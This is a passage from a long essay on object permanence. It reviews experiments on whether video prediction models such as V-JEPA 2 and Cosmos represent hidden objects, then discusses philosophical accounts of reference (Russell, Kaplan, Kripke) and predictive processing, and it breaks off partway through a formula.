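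A model that had forgotten the ball would probably fill the strip with background, so 50% is the wrong baseline. Xie and Alanwar therefore ran the same test on scenes that never contained a ball. They also calculated the score of a rule that repeats the last visible view of the strip. The table gives the results for the middle-sized of the three released versions of V-JEPA 2.

| Share of scenes read as "ball present", by time since the ball was last visible | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s | 2.93 s |
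|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball: V-JEPA 2 | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% | 0% |
| Moving ball: none ever drawn | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Moving ball: last view repeated | 98% | 100% | 92% | 58% | 8% |
| Stationary ball: V-JEPA 2 | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% | 25% |
| Stationary ball: none ever drawn | 67% | 23% | 7% | 0% | 2% |
| Stationary ball: last view repeated | 92% | 80% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

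V-JEPA 2's predictions indicate that a moving ball is absent within 0.3 seconds of it being hidden, and this happens just as fast in the smaller and larger versions of the model. A stationary ball stays in the predictions longer, but over time V-JEPA 2 keeps it less reliably than a rule that repeats the last view and uses no knowledge of objects.

The percentages show only which version the prediction is closer to, so they make the loss look more complete than it is. On a scale where 0 is the version without the ball and 1 is the version with it, the prediction for a moving ball is at 0.43 after half a second, compared with 0.14 when no ball was ever drawn. The prediction therefore keeps a trace of the ball, though usually too little to bring it closer to the version with the ball.

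The result also depends on how much of the frame is visible. In its original training, V-JEPA 2 predicted blocks missing from every frame of a clip, with about 90% of the picture removed. When Xie and Alanwar hid the ball in a similar way, the middle-sized model kept it for 1.1 seconds, but the other two still lost it within 0.3 seconds. They suggest that the model normally fills a gap using what surrounds it at the same moment, and that the middle-sized version uses earlier moments when little around the gap is visible. In another test, they made the ball visible again in the last four frames. This changed the model's prediction only for the moment just before the ball reappeared, where the share rose from 0% to 15%. Their explanation fits these results, but they present it as a hypothesis because they did not isolate the cause.

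### Information the prediction leaves out

In another set of scenes, an opaque box closed over the ball and moved on with it inside. A probe on the encoder's features for the box identified whether the ball was inside with 91% to 100% accuracy for the remaining 3.5 seconds of the clip. The encoder processes the whole clip at once, including the frames from before the box closed, so this result does not show that its features would still contain this information in a later clip.

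In matched scenes, the box opened again and the predictor had to fill in what was inside. Xie and Alanwar applied the encoder's probe to the predictor's output. The probe detected the ball in 2% of scenes when the ball had been in the box for half a second, and in none when it had been there for a second or more. Information about the ball was available in the same clip, but the model made almost no use of it to predict the contents of the box.

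A new probe, trained on the predictor's output, still distinguished scenes with a ball in the box from control scenes at least 99% of the time. The ball's earlier appearance therefore affected the output in some consistent way, but the output did not represent a ball in the box the way the encoder's features do. A probe's success can therefore show very little about what a model predicts, even when the probe is trained on the prediction itself.

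Byrnes said that models produced by predictive training hold partial information about hidden things and draw inferences from it. The encoder's features only weakly support the claim that models hold this information, because Ehrlich and colleagues found that probes can score well even on untrained networks. Drawing inferences from the information would require the prediction to depend on it, and V-JEPA 2's prediction for a ball in a closed box hardly does.

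In videos of real hands, information about the hidden object was largely missing from the encoder as well, so the predictor had little to use. When Xie and Alanwar added a coin to videos of an open palm, a probe detected it in the encoder's features 75% to 89% of the time. Once the hand had closed, this fell to between 56% and 59%, only a little better than guessing.

### A ball that stays put and a ball that is carried

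Xie and Alanwar also tested a generative model, Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict1-4B. This matters because Byrnes's claim was about generative models, so he could object that V-JEPA 2 is the wrong kind of model to test it on. Cosmos-Predict1-4B turns video into a sequence of tokens and predicts later tokens from earlier ones, much as a language model does with text. It gives each possible token a probability, so Xie and Alanwar could compare the probability of a ball in the opened box with the probability of an empty box.

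This comparison needs a baseline, because factors other than memory could make a ball more or less likely to appear in a box. One control used a box that had never contained a ball. In another, a ball rolled out of the frame as the box closed.

If the box stayed where it was, Cosmos favoured the ball more strongly than in the second control in 97% of scenes after about one second and in 87% after about two. If the box moved, this was true in only 53% and 23% of scenes. The earlier frames had made a ball more likely somewhere in the scene without connecting it to the moving box, since Cosmos favoured a ball at least as strongly when the ball had left the frame. A comparison with only the box that had never held a ball would have suggested that Cosmos remembered the ball in the moving box in at least 90% of scenes. In the hotel film, a model like this might predict that a sock will turn up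 in the room without specifically predicting that it will be in the suitcase the traveller has carried upstairs.

VideoMAE, an older model that reconstructs missing pixels, kept almost nothing. Its large version retained the biggest ball for 0.3 seconds.

If a model keeps predicting a hidden object in the same place, that is only weak evidence that it represents the object, because repeating the last view of the scene would produce the same prediction. Suppose a sock is packed in a suitcase. If the suitcase stays on the bed, a model can predict its contents by copying part of an earlier image. If someone carries the suitcase to another room, the model has to update the sock's location whenever the suitcase moves.

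Xie and Alanwar also found that the two abilities did not improve together when they trained the smallest V-JEPA 2 further on natural video. With blocks missing from every frame, the model learned to keep a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds but still lost a stationary one. When they added blocks that went missing partway through a clip, along with a few artificial container scenes, it kept the stationary ball to the end of the test. But it now tended to predict that moving balls had stopped. In 82% of scenes, its prediction after 0.8 seconds was closest to a ball that had stopped where it was last visible.

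Xie and Alanwar note that nearly all their readings come from one program that draws simple scenes in which objects move in straight lines at a single speed. They have not run the two-world test on real footage of objects passing out of view. They also did not test later or action-conditioned versions of V-JEPA 2, or any model with a built-in memory, which would show how high a score on the test can go. They ran Cosmos at a lower resolution than it was trained for, and they cannot explain why it rated a ball in the moving box as less likely than in the control after two seconds.

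### Events that stop when the camera turns away

Things often change while they are hidden. A bath keeps filling after someone shuts the bathroom door, and a good prediction of the next view has to allow for that. In the example of the ball in one of two boxes, an observer who gets no new readings still has to allow for the chance that the ball has moved.

In *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026) tested this in video generation models using STEVO-Bench, a set of 225 tasks. Each task has a starting image and a text that sets off a process, such as water pouring into a glass. Partway through, something blocks the view, the lights go out, or the camera turns away and back. A vision-language model then judged whether the process had continued while it was out of view, whether it obeyed physics, and whether the scene was still consistent. The model's judgments agreed with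 those of human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

Every model succeeded in less than 10% of the tasks. Google's Veo 3 reached 8.7% and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro 8.1%. In one example, an air mattress with an open valve stopped deflating when the lights went out. When Ma and colleagues ran tasks on these two models without interrupting the view, the process moved forward in 84.6% of the videos, compared with 17.4% when the view was interrupted. The models can therefore generate rising water and deflating mattresses, but these processes rarely continue while they are hidden.

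A failure to continue most of the processes can't be excused on the grounds that there is no real mattress for a generated video to misrepresent, or that someone might have closed the valve in the dark. Those objections could excuse only an occasional video.

Models that let the user steer the camera did even worse, and the process continued in fewer than 5% of their videos. Ma and colleagues suggest that the models' training data is partly responsible, because much of the footage with complicated camera movements comes from computer renderings of motionless scenes. They also looked at VMem, which has a separate memory for earlier views. It reproduced the starting scene accurately after the camera turned back, but the process had not advanced. Its memory stores how things looked, which encourages the model to reproduce them unchanged.

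*Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a larger test, WRBench, using 9,600 videos from 23 models. In a typical case, a cat on the bedroom floor starts to jump onto the bed, the camera turns away, and the cat should be on the bed when the camera returns. A model can fail to show this for reasons unrelated to hidden objects. For example, the camera may never turn, or the cat may move with the camera and stay in view. Lu and colleagues therefore scored the final state only in videos where the object left the view and came back clearly enough to judge.

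In those videos, objects that returned to view tended to be in the same state as when they left it. Models did worse when an object should have changed in place than when it should have moved somewhere else. The 14-billion-parameter version of the Wan model scored slightly lower on the state of returning objects than the 1.3-billion-parameter version (0.62 versus 0.66, on a scale from 0 to 1).

A newer system avoids the problem by generating a 360-degree video of the surroundings alongside the main one, so the object never goes entirely out of view (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2026, *World Observer*). When a person walks out of the main picture, the panorama still shows them walking, and the main picture can use their new position when the camera turns back. Choi and colleagues report that the system generates motion out of view much better than other models do. They argue that models with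 an internal memory have to infer what happened from old information, and that these inferences become less reliable the longer the gap lasts. But their method makes the hidden event visible, so it provides little evidence about whether a model can represent something it has no picture of, such as the contents of a closed suitcase.

These results count against the claim that any predictive learner represents hidden objects, if representing an object includes tracking how it changes. They don't contradict the argument about optimal predictors, because these models are far from optimal and little of their training may have depended on what happens out of view.

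### Training on hidden objects directly

A small amount of extra training can change this. Xie and Alanwar trained V-JEPA 2's predictor for 3,000 more steps on artificial scenes in which a ball enters a box and the box later opens. The original training took up to 252,000 steps. Before the extra training, the middle-sized model's prediction contained the ball in at most 17% of scenes. Afterwards, it contained the ball in 100% of them, whether the box moved or stayed still, and at every delay up to 2.9 seconds. In both kinds of control scene, the figure stayed between 0% and 2%.

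The test scenes came from the same program as the training scenes, so a perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. With natural video as the background, the score was between 85% and 97%. The retrained model also kept predicting the ball when it should not have. In the test with the uncovered strip, when the last frames showed that the ball was gone, the prediction for the hidden interval still contained it in at least 65% of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds. Xie and Alanwar conclude that training gave the model a prior that hidden objects persist, and that the later evidence did not revise it.

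The same training raised the model's score on the original IntPhys test from 84.2% to 93.3%, but a higher score did not mean that the prediction contained the hidden object. Similar training without the container task raised the score to 94.3%, yet that model kept a ball in a closed box in at most 30% of scenes. Even training on scenes in which every object jumped to a random place in each frame raised the score to 88.7%. Xie and Alanwar draw this conclusion about benchmark scores only for their own models, because their version of the test does not reproduce all of the published scores.

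Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, did this kind of training on a much larger scale. Their project, WROP, consists of 150 programs that each produce 10,000 short animations, 1.5 million in all. Ninety programs are about permanence and sixty about solidity. In one of the container tasks, two marked boxes close over different objects, swap places and open again. A model receives the first half of the animation and must generate the second, so it has to connect each object with its box rather than with a position on the screen.

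Zhang and colleagues trained PWM-WROP, a video model with 16 billion parameters, on the animations. Twenty people compared its answers with those of 13 other models on 300 questions, two from each program. PWM-WROP ranked third overall and first among the four models that continue a given video. Its Elo rating was 44 points below those of the two commercial systems that tied for first, which means that people would prefer a leader's answer to PWM-WROP's about 56% of the time.

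A ranking shows which answers people preferred, but not how often the right object was in the right box. The 300 questions also came from the same 150 programs as the training animations, with changes to details such as colours and lighting. PWM-WROP may have learned to keep track of what a container holds, or it may have learned how these particular animations end. To tell which, researchers would need to test it on kinds of containers and movements that none of the 150 programs produce.

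## How can a thought pick out one object known only by description?

Suppose a video model keeps predicting that a sock is inside a shut suitcase, and updates the sock's predicted location whenever someone moves the suitcase. This would show what information the model contains, but not whether that information is about that particular sock or only about whatever is in the suitcase. Philosophers have debated the same question about people's thoughts for more than a century, using examples about spies, murderers and undiscovered planets.

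### Knowing a thing and knowing a description of it

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell set out the distinction behind this debate in *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description* (1912). A person is acquainted with something if they are directly aware of it, without inference. A person knows something by description if they know that exactly one thing has a certain property. For example, we know the man in the iron mask, a French prisoner of unknown identity, only by description.

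Russell held that someone who looks at a table is acquainted only with its apparent colour, shape and texture, and knows the table itself by description, as "the physical object which causes" those appearances. On this view, the host knows even the suitcase by description, and knows the sock by a longer description, as the thing inside the object that causes these appearances. Opening the suitcase gives the host more evidence about the sock, but the host still knows it by description. Byrnes made a similar claim, for different reasons, when he said that everything is known only in part.

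Russell analysed "the thing in the suitcase is soft" as a claim that exactly one thing is in the suitcase and that it is soft. With S for "is in the suitcase" and F for "is soft", logicians write this as

∃x (Sx ∧ ∀y (Sy → y = x) ∧ Fx)

The thought that the thing in the suitcase is soft can be written as a formula: there is an x in the suitcase, anything in the suitcase is that x, and x is soft. The formula contains no reference to the sock the guest packed, so it would be the same if the guest had packed an apple.

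Russell had argued in an earlier paper of the same title that nobody can make a judgement without knowing what it is about. He concluded that every thought consists entirely of things the thinker is acquainted with, so the sock cannot be part of the host's thought. Russell thought people often want to make a judgement about the thing itself but can't. Only the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck could make a judgement that had Bismarck himself as a part. Everyone else can only describe that judgement and know that it is true.

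We can still know more about some objects known by description than about others. Someone who knows of the longest-lived person in history only by that description knows nothing about them beyond what follows from it, but historians know many further facts about the man in the iron mask. The suitcase's contents are more like the man in the mask, because a host who hears a thud learns something about them that does not follow from their being in a suitcase.

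Most philosophers now think that people can have thoughts about ordinary objects, not only about appearances. In *Singular Representation*, Openshaw (2018) explains the usual view with the example of Alice, who looks at Leonard the cat and thinks he is hungry. This is a singular thought, about that particular cat. Alice can also think about the first cat born at sea, whichever cat that was. That thought is descriptive, and she could have had it even if the cat that fits the description had never existed. The host's thought about the sock could be of either kind.

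### Having a particular thing in mind

In *Reference and Definite Descriptions*, Donnellan (1966) argued that Russell overlooked one of the two ways speakers use descriptions. Suppose someone finds Smith's body, sees how brutal the killing was, and says "Smith's murderer is insane" without knowing who did it. Donnellan calls this the attributive use, because the speaker is talking about whoever fits the description. If Jones is on trial for the murder and behaves oddly in the dock, an onlooker who says the same sentence is using the description referentially, to call attention to Jones.

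If Smith in fact killed himself, the person who found the body has not called anyone insane, but the onlooker has still called Jones insane, and Jones could complain about it.

If a host asks a guest out of curiosity, "What is the thing in your suitcase?", the host is using the description attributively. But if the host had watched the guest pack a red sock and asked, "Is the thing in your suitcase made of wool?", the question would be about the sock, even if the guest had since moved it to a coat pocket.

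Donnellan accepts that an attributive description can fit one particular thing, which he, like Russell, calls the description's denotation, but he denies that the speaker refers to that thing. In 1960, someone might have said that the Republican candidate for president in 1964 would be a conservative. That description turned out to fit Barry Goldwater, but Donnellan thought it would be wrong to say that the speaker had unknowingly been talking about him. By the same reasoning, the curious host's description denotes the sock, but the host is not referring to it.

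A thought can be about whatever fits a description even when the thinker is sure what fits it. During the trial, someone certain of Jones's guilt could still argue that anyone who killed Smith so cruelly must be insane. If the murderer turned out to be another man, who was insane, the speaker would have been right. Similarly, a host may be 99% sure that the suitcase holds a sock because most suitcases hold clothes, but that confidence does not turn a thought about whatever is inside into a thought about a particular sock.

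### The shortest spy

Kaplan asked a similar question about beliefs in *Quantifying In* (1968). In his example, Ralph believes that there are spies and that no two of them are the same height, so he concludes that the shortest spy is a spy. If there is a shortest spy, it seems to follow that there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy. That would normally mean Ralph suspects a particular person, but he has nobody in mind.

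Kaplan proposed three conditions for a name or description to connect a thinker with an object in the way that such a belief requires:

- It must fit the object.
- It must be *of* the object, meaning that the object played the right part in how the thinker came to have it.
- It must be vivid, or detailed enough to make the object a major character in the thinker's picture of the world.

He explained the second condition with pictures. Portraits of identical twins may look exactly alike, but each is of the twin who sat for it. A police artist's sketch is of the criminal the witnesses described, even if it looks nothing like him. Ralph's description is not of the shortest spy in this sense, because the spy had no part in Ralph's reasoning.

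Whether the host meets the second condition depends on the evidence. If the suitcase has stood silently in the hall, the sock has not shaped the host's thoughts, and the host is in the same position as Ralph. A thud from the sock would change that. In another of Kaplan's examples, Holmes has just examined a murder victim. "The murderer" fits the murderer and is of him, since he caused what Holmes is looking at, but Holmes does not yet have anyone in mind. More clues would add detail until, at some point, Holmes had the murderer in mind. Kaplan gave no exact threshold and thought that it depends partly on the thinker's interests. The host would usually meet all three conditions at once by opening the suitcase.

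Cohen (2008) notes that Kaplan later retracted part of this account in a paper called "Dthat".

### Giving the contents a name

The host might try to get around these conditions by announcing, "I'll call whatever is in there Felix." Kaplan rejected this shortcut. He did not think he could form beliefs about the first child born in the twenty-second century just by naming that child "Newman 1".

The British philosopher Gareth Evans discussed a similar name, "Julius", for whoever invented the zip. Evans accepted that the name refers to the inventor, but held that using it adds nothing to what a person believes. On his view, someone who believes that Julius was clever just believes that whoever invented the zip was clever, and a host who believes that Felix is soft believes only that whatever is in the suitcase is soft.

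A name does make a difference when people discuss how things might have been. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke distinguished giving the meaning of a name from fixing its reference. The host uses "whatever is in there" once, to fix what "Felix" refers to, and the name then refers to that same thing in every situation the host describes. If the guest had packed an apple instead, the thing in the suitcase would have been an apple, but Felix would have been a sock in a drawer at home.

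One of Kripke's examples is the planet Neptune. In the 1840s the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier inferred an unseen planet from irregularities in the motion of Uranus. Kripke supposes that Le Verrier introduced "Neptune" as a name for whatever planet caused the irregularities. In 1846 astronomers in Berlin found the planet close to the position he had calculated. If something had knocked Neptune off course a million years earlier, it would not have caused the irregularities, but it would still have been Neptune.

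Le Verrier later explained an irregularity in Mercury's motion in the same way, by proposing an unseen planet, Vulcan, closer to the Sun. Vulcan does not exist, and general relativity accounts for Mercury's motion without it. According to *Kripke Was Right Even If He Was Wrong*, Kripke treated Vulcan like Sherlock Holmes. In *Vacuous Names and Fictional Entities*, Kripke argued that a sentence with an empty name expresses no genuine proposition, because nobody can say which possible situations would make it true. A real detective who happened to have done everything Holmes does in the stories would still not be Holmes, because the stories have no connection to him. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz expects that Kripke would make the same point about "Vulcan is smaller than Mercury".

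Le Verrier twice used good observations to describe an unseen planet that would explain them. The name "Neptune" referred to a planet and "Vulcan" did not, because only Neptune existed. Nothing in Le Verrier's thinking had to differ between the two cases. A generative model could include a latent variable for the unseen planet's position in both, and that variable would help fit the observations each time.

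Kripke thought that people rarely name things by description. Many people know nothing about the logician Kurt Gödel except that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose he had taken the proof from a man called Schmidt. If "Gödel" meant whoever found the proof, these people would have been talking about Schmidt all along, and Kripke thought they would not. In his alternative picture, parents name a baby and the name spreads from speaker to speaker. Each new speaker intends to use it for the same person as the speaker they learned it from. Through this chain, someone can refer to Gödel even if everything they believe about him is false.

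A name could reach the host in the same way. Suppose the guest calls a lucky sock Mortimer and mentions on arrival that Mortimer is in the suitcase. The host thinks Mortimer is a hamster and worries that Mortimer doesn't have enough air. On Kripke's account, this worry is about the sock because the host got the name from the guest, who gave it to the sock. The worry would still be about the sock if the guest had left the sock at home by mistake, even though "the thing in the suitcase" would then not fit it.

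### Mental files

The philosopher François Recanati applies a similar idea to thoughts. On his account, a person keeps a mental file of information about each thing they think about. The file refers to the thing the information comes from, through a link such as sight or memory, even if some of the information is wrong. Recanati also allows a person to open a file before they have such a link, if they expect to get one. The host could do this for the contents of the suitcase, and seeing the sock would then provide the link. Openshaw defends a related view, on which the link must give the person a reliable way to form true beliefs about the object.

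Mental files are much like the variables for objects in an open-universe model. Both keep the information about an object together when the object moves. Both can also be wrong in the same way, as when a reader has separate files for Scott and Yvain, who are the same person.

The table shows what each account implies for the host if the suitcase has given no sign of its contents.

| Account | While the suitcase is closed | Once it is open |
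|---|---|---|
| Russell | The thought is about whatever single thing is inside | The host still knows the sock by description, as the cause of what they see |
| Donnellan | The curious host's words denote the sock but do not refer to it | The host can refer to the sock, even with a wrong description |
| Kaplan | The host has no beliefs about the sock in particular | The host usually has such beliefs |
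| Evans | A name for the contents refers to the sock but adds no new thought | The host can think about the sock by seeing it |
| Kripke | A name for the contents refers to the sock | The name still refers to the sock after the guest puts it in a drawer |
| Recanati | The host can open a file, but it has no link to the sock yet | Seeing the sock provides the link |

Some of these accounts are about words and others are about thoughts, so they conflict less than they appear to in the table. Kripke's claim that "Felix" refers to the sock is compatible with Evans's claim that the name gives the host nothing new to believe. Apart from Russell, most of these philosophers either hold that a host with no evidence from the sock does not yet have a singular thought about it or leave that question open.

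### Two suitcases alike in every respect

The examples so far have assumed that the host is at least thinking about the right suitcase, but a description alone cannot guarantee this. *Strawson and the "Space" of Sound* (Bayne, 2005) explains the philosopher Peter Strawson's argument that however detailed a description of an object is, a second object could also fit it.

Suppose a distant region of the universe matched this one in every quality. It would contain a hall with the same scuffed suitcase, the same kind of sock inside, and a host wondering about it. Any purely qualitative description of the suitcase, however detailed, would fit both. On Russell's analysis, a thought about "the thing in the suitcase" that used only such a description would be false, because two things would fit it. But it is hard to believe that a suitcase billions of light years away could affect whether the host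 is right about the one in the hall.

Strawson's solution was to connect the description to something the thinker can pick out by pointing. The host can think of *that* suitcase without having to describe it. Russell had already accepted something similar. He thought a description such as "the first Chancellor of the German Empire" is useful only if it leads back to a particular thing the thinker is acquainted with, such as a report they have heard or read.

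Either of two kinds of link could settle which suitcase the host means. One is causal, in that light from the suitcase reaches the host's eyes and the host's memory holds traces of it. The other is indexical and works like the words "this" and "here", which pick out different things depending on who uses them and where. When the two hosts think "this suitcase", each means the one in their own hall, even though exactly the same thing is going on in both heads. Openshaw agrees that Strawson's example shows a need for singular thought, but argues that it does not require a special kind of mental content.

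Once a link has settled which suitcase the host means, the host can pick out the sock by description, as whatever is inside that suitcase. The sock does not need to have affected the host at all. The host's thought is singular about the suitcase but picks out the sock only by description, so the host would have had the same thought if the guest had packed an apple.

This two-step account also covers several items on cubefox's list. Tomorrow's dinner has not affected anyone yet, but "the dinner I will eat tomorrow" starts from the thinker and the present day. The person at the door is whoever rang *that* bell. Mathematical objects may not need such a starting point, since the numeral "9", in Kaplan's example, picks out the same number in all possible circumstances.

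### When the suitcase is empty, holds two things or is swapped

If the suitcase is empty, Russell's analysis makes "the thing in the suitcase is soft" false. Strawson, as Donnellan reports, counted such statements as neither true nor false. For the referential use, Donnellan's answer depends on what the speaker has noticed. He imagines a speaker who sees a distant figure and asks whether the man with the walking stick is the professor of history. If the man is actually carrying an umbrella, the question is still about him, and if the figure is actually a rock, the question is about the rock. If the speaker saw only a trick of the light, the speaker has perhaps failed to refer at all. So a host who hears a rustle in the empty suitcase and asks about "the thing in there" may be referring to the loose lining that made the sound.

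If thinking is a relation to an object, it is puzzling how someone can think about something that does not exist, and how two such thoughts can differ. In *Is Intentionality a Relation?* (Bourget and Mendelovici, 2023), a philosophical dialogue, one character suggests treating such thoughts as a separate kind. Another objects that they feel the same as other thoughts and affect behaviour in the same way.

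The two-step account avoids part of this problem. A host who wonders what is in an empty suitcase, and then what is in an empty fridge, has two different thoughts, because one is linked to the suitcase and the other to the fridge, both of which exist. Le Verrier's thought about Vulcan likewise started from a real object, Mercury. Santa Claus and Pegasus are harder cases, because it is less clear what real thing a thought about either of them starts from.

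If the suitcase holds both a sock and an apple, "the thing in the suitcase" fits neither of them on Russell's analysis, though "the contents of the suitcase" can describe them together. If the apple makes a thud and the sock smells of wool, the host may also combine the evidence and imagine a single heavy, woollen object. Kaplan compares such a mixture to a photograph of one man's head on another man's body. He would look for the largest part of the host's description that comes from a single object and also fits it. Here, one such part comes from the apple and another from the sock. If both are vivid enough, the host believes of the apple and the sock that they are one object.

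Even a single sock may not count as exactly one object. Sandgren (2022), in *Thought and Talk in a Generous World*, discusses a cat with 1,001 loose hairs. Some metaphysicians hold that the cat without the first hair is one object and the cat without the second is another. People don't use the word "cat" precisely enough to select just one of them. Sandgren argues that thinking about a cat doesn't require selecting one object from a complete list of what exists. If this is right, a loose thread doesn't prevent the host from thinking about the sock. The argument may not help with a sock and an apple, since the host would care which of them made the thud.

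Suppose a guest leaves a suitcase containing a sock in the hall, and overnight the guest's sister swaps it for one containing an apple. Sight and memory normally pick out the same suitcase, but now the host sees the one with the apple and remembers the one with the sock. If the host looks across the hall and wonders what is in *that* suitcase, the thought is about the apple, but if the host wonders what was in the suitcase the guest carried in last night, it is about the sock. If the host named the contents "Felix" the evening before, "Felix" still refers to the sock, so "Felix is in the hall" was true at bedtime and is false by breakfast.

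The host has no reason to keep these thoughts separate and would probably add the new information to the old file. Kaplan considers a similar case, in which Fred introduces a man called Wyman to Ralph as "Ortcutt". Ralph then has one name for both men, but Kaplan thought that meeting Wyman in person may outweigh the fainter connection to Ortcutt. By this standard, the host's thought would be more about the suitcase in the hall than the other one, and increasingly so as the host spent more time with it. Some of the host's thoughts that morning are therefore clearly about one suitcase or the other, and for others there may be no definite answer.

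### What a latent variable leaves out

A latent variable can supply the descriptive part of the host's thought. In the suitcase model, z is identified by its effects, since it makes a thud likely if it is an apple and unlikely if it is a sock. Le Verrier described Neptune in much the same way, by its effects on things he could observe. A generative model also handles an empty suitcase or one that holds two things well, and both cases are awkward for descriptions.

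However, none of the model's probabilities identifies a particular suitcase. In the duplicate region, the other host has the same prior and likelihoods, hears an identical thud, and gives an apple the same posterior probability of 0.82. Both hosts are misled, each about a different sock. Adding variables would not help, because the other host's model would have them too. Defining z as the contents of "the suitcase that is causing this input" would fail for the same reason. "This input" refers to a different input for each host only because they are in different places.

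Kripke makes a similar point about names. Suppose someone learned the name "Cicero" from people talking about the Roman orator, but wrongly remembers hearing it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. On Kripke's view, this person refers to the orator, because reference depends on how the name actually reached them, not on how they believe it did.

A defender of Byrnes can reply that a model's input links it to a particular object. The host receives light from the suitcase in this hall and none from its twin, so the host's probabilities are about the suitcase in this hall. Byrnes had said from the start that things in the world are among the causes of sensory input. This reply handles the duplicates and explains why the engineer could not tell from a record of the host's brain which suitcase the host was thinking about. It also gives a plausible result for artificial videos. When a computer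 program draws a ball rolling into a box, the input comes from the program, and there is no real ball for the video model to represent.

The objection is that the input has many causes, and the reply needs a way to select one. The light from the suitcase came from the hall lamp and passed through the host's glasses, but the host is not thinking about the lamp or the glasses. A rule for which causes count is already part of a theory of reference. Kaplan had this difficulty in saying whom a picture is of. It was not enough that the person played a significant part in producing it, because then all of an artist's paintings would be of the artist. He added that the person must "serve as object for the picture", but he did not define this. Kripke also says that not every causal chain is enough for reference. One may lead from the name "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, but children who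 use the name are probably not referring to him.

A sock that makes no sound inside the suitcase has not caused any of the host's input. The input can at most link the host to the suitcase, and the model then has to represent the sock as the thing inside it. But z might instead stand for the suitcase's tendency to thud when tilted and to look a certain way when open. The input and the predictions would be the same in either case, as with the moving ball and the faulty sensor.

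Byrnes could accept that some rule is needed but deny that it would teach us anything, as he did for the two restaurant listings. But cubefox could answer that without such a rule, nothing explains why the thought's accuracy depends on what is in the suitcase and not on the lamp.

Kripke suspected that attempts to define reference without mentioning reference are very likely to fail, but he said that each one has to be judged on its merits. Some philosophers have tried to define it by a match between the structure of a model and the structure of the world. Others have tried to define it by what selection or training shaped an internal state to do.

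## Does the structure of a generative model settle what it is about?

Most of the recent debate about structure and aboutness concerns predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input. On this theory, the brain's generative model has several levels, each of which predicts the activity of the one below. The difference between the predicted and actual activity, called the prediction error, passes upwards, and the higher level revises its estimate to reduce it. The brain can also reduce the error by moving the body until the input fits the prediction. Neuroscientists have not settled whether brains work like this, but the same questions about structure and aboutness arise for any system that learns a generative model from its input.

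### A map of causes

In 2007 the philosopher William Ramsey complained that cognitive scientists call almost anything a representation if it comes between a stimulus and a response. Gładziejewski (2016), in *Predictive coding and representationalism*, tried to show that generative models deserve the name by comparing them with maps, which everyone accepts as representations. He listed four features of a map:

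- Its structure resembles the structure of the terrain.
- It guides its user's actions, which tend to succeed because of that resemblance.
- It can do this while the terrain is out of sight.
- Its user can find out that it is wrong, for example by walking into a wall where the map shows a street.

Gładziejewski took his definition of structural resemblance from the philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie. Two systems resemble each other in structure if at least some of the parts and relations in one can be matched with parts and relations in the other, so that when parts of one are related, their counterparts are related in the corresponding way. A map of England resembles England in this sense, even though its dots don't look like cities, because the dot for London is closer to the dot for Oxford than to the dot for Leeds, as the cities themselves are.

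He argued that a generative model matches the world in its likelihoods, in the links between its latent variables and in its priors. In the suitcase example, the likelihoods would match how often an apple or a sock causes a thud. The links would match how things affect one another, such as the contents moving with the suitcase. The priors would match how often travellers pack apples and socks. The model also has the other features of a map. It guides the host's actions and works while the host is in another room, and the host can discover a mistake when the lid opens and there is no smell of fruit.

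According to Gładziejewski, resemblance alone is not enough to make one thing represent another. A key has to match its lock to open it, but nobody thinks the key represents the lock.

Wiese accepted most of this in *What are the contents of representations in predictive processing?* but pointed out that a system can follow Bayes' rule without having a variable for any probability. Suppose the host expects the suitcase to weigh 10 kilograms, then lifts it and judges that it weighs 14. If both estimates are equally reliable and their errors follow a bell curve, Bayes' rule gives the average, 12. To calculate this, the host's brain needs only the two estimates and the reliability of each. On Wiese's account, the way the variables depend on one another has to match the world, such as how the sound depends on the contents.

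### What a part gets from the whole

In the exchange with Byrnes, cubefox objected that the part of the brain that stands for the contents of the suitcase does not resemble a sock. On the account in Kiefer and Hohwy (2018), *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, it does not have to, because the model as a whole resembles the world and each part gets its content from its place in the whole, as a dot on a map does. The variable for the contents is linked to the variables for the suitcase's position, weight and sound. Those links match real dependencies whether the suitcase holds a sock or an apple, so the variable can represent the contents without the host knowing which it is.

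The local who used two fists to explain the way to the gas station is a similar case. Neither fist resembles a place, but their arrangement resembles that of the station and the intersection. A code word, however, may have no arrangement at all. Facchin, in *Are generative models structural representations?*, imagines stipulating that "§" stands for the fact that his father is a certain number of years older than he is. No parts of the sign match the father and the son, so representation in general does not require resemblance. A defender can still claim that minds represent by resemblance and that code words get their meaning from the people who use them.

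In Kiefer and Hohwy's internalist version, content depends on what goes on inside the system. Their main reason is that people can imagine things that don't exist, as when someone works out a route through an imaginary city. They conclude that a generative model primarily represents a possible world whose causes depend on each other as the model's variables do. In perception and action, one can then compare this possible world with the real one.

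On this view, a variable's content comes from its role in the system's inferences. A value of the host's variable means "apple" partly because a thud makes that value more probable and because the value leads the host to expect a smell of fruit. In Kiefer and Hohwy's example, the thought that it is raining leads to the thought that the street is wet.

### Two measures of error

Kiefer and Hohwy measure misrepresentation with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Let p(z|x) be the exact posterior that follows from the system's own generative model, and let q(z) be the approximation that the system reaches. The divergence is

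KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z) log [q(z) / p(z|x)], summed over all values of z

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. After the thud, the exact posterior was 0.82 for an apple and 0.18 for a sock. If the host's brain settles on 0.5 for each, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.82) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.18), or about 0.26 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

A system can reduce the divergence without first working out the exact posterior. The divergence equals log p(x) − L, where

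L = Σ q(z) log [p(x, z) / q(z)]

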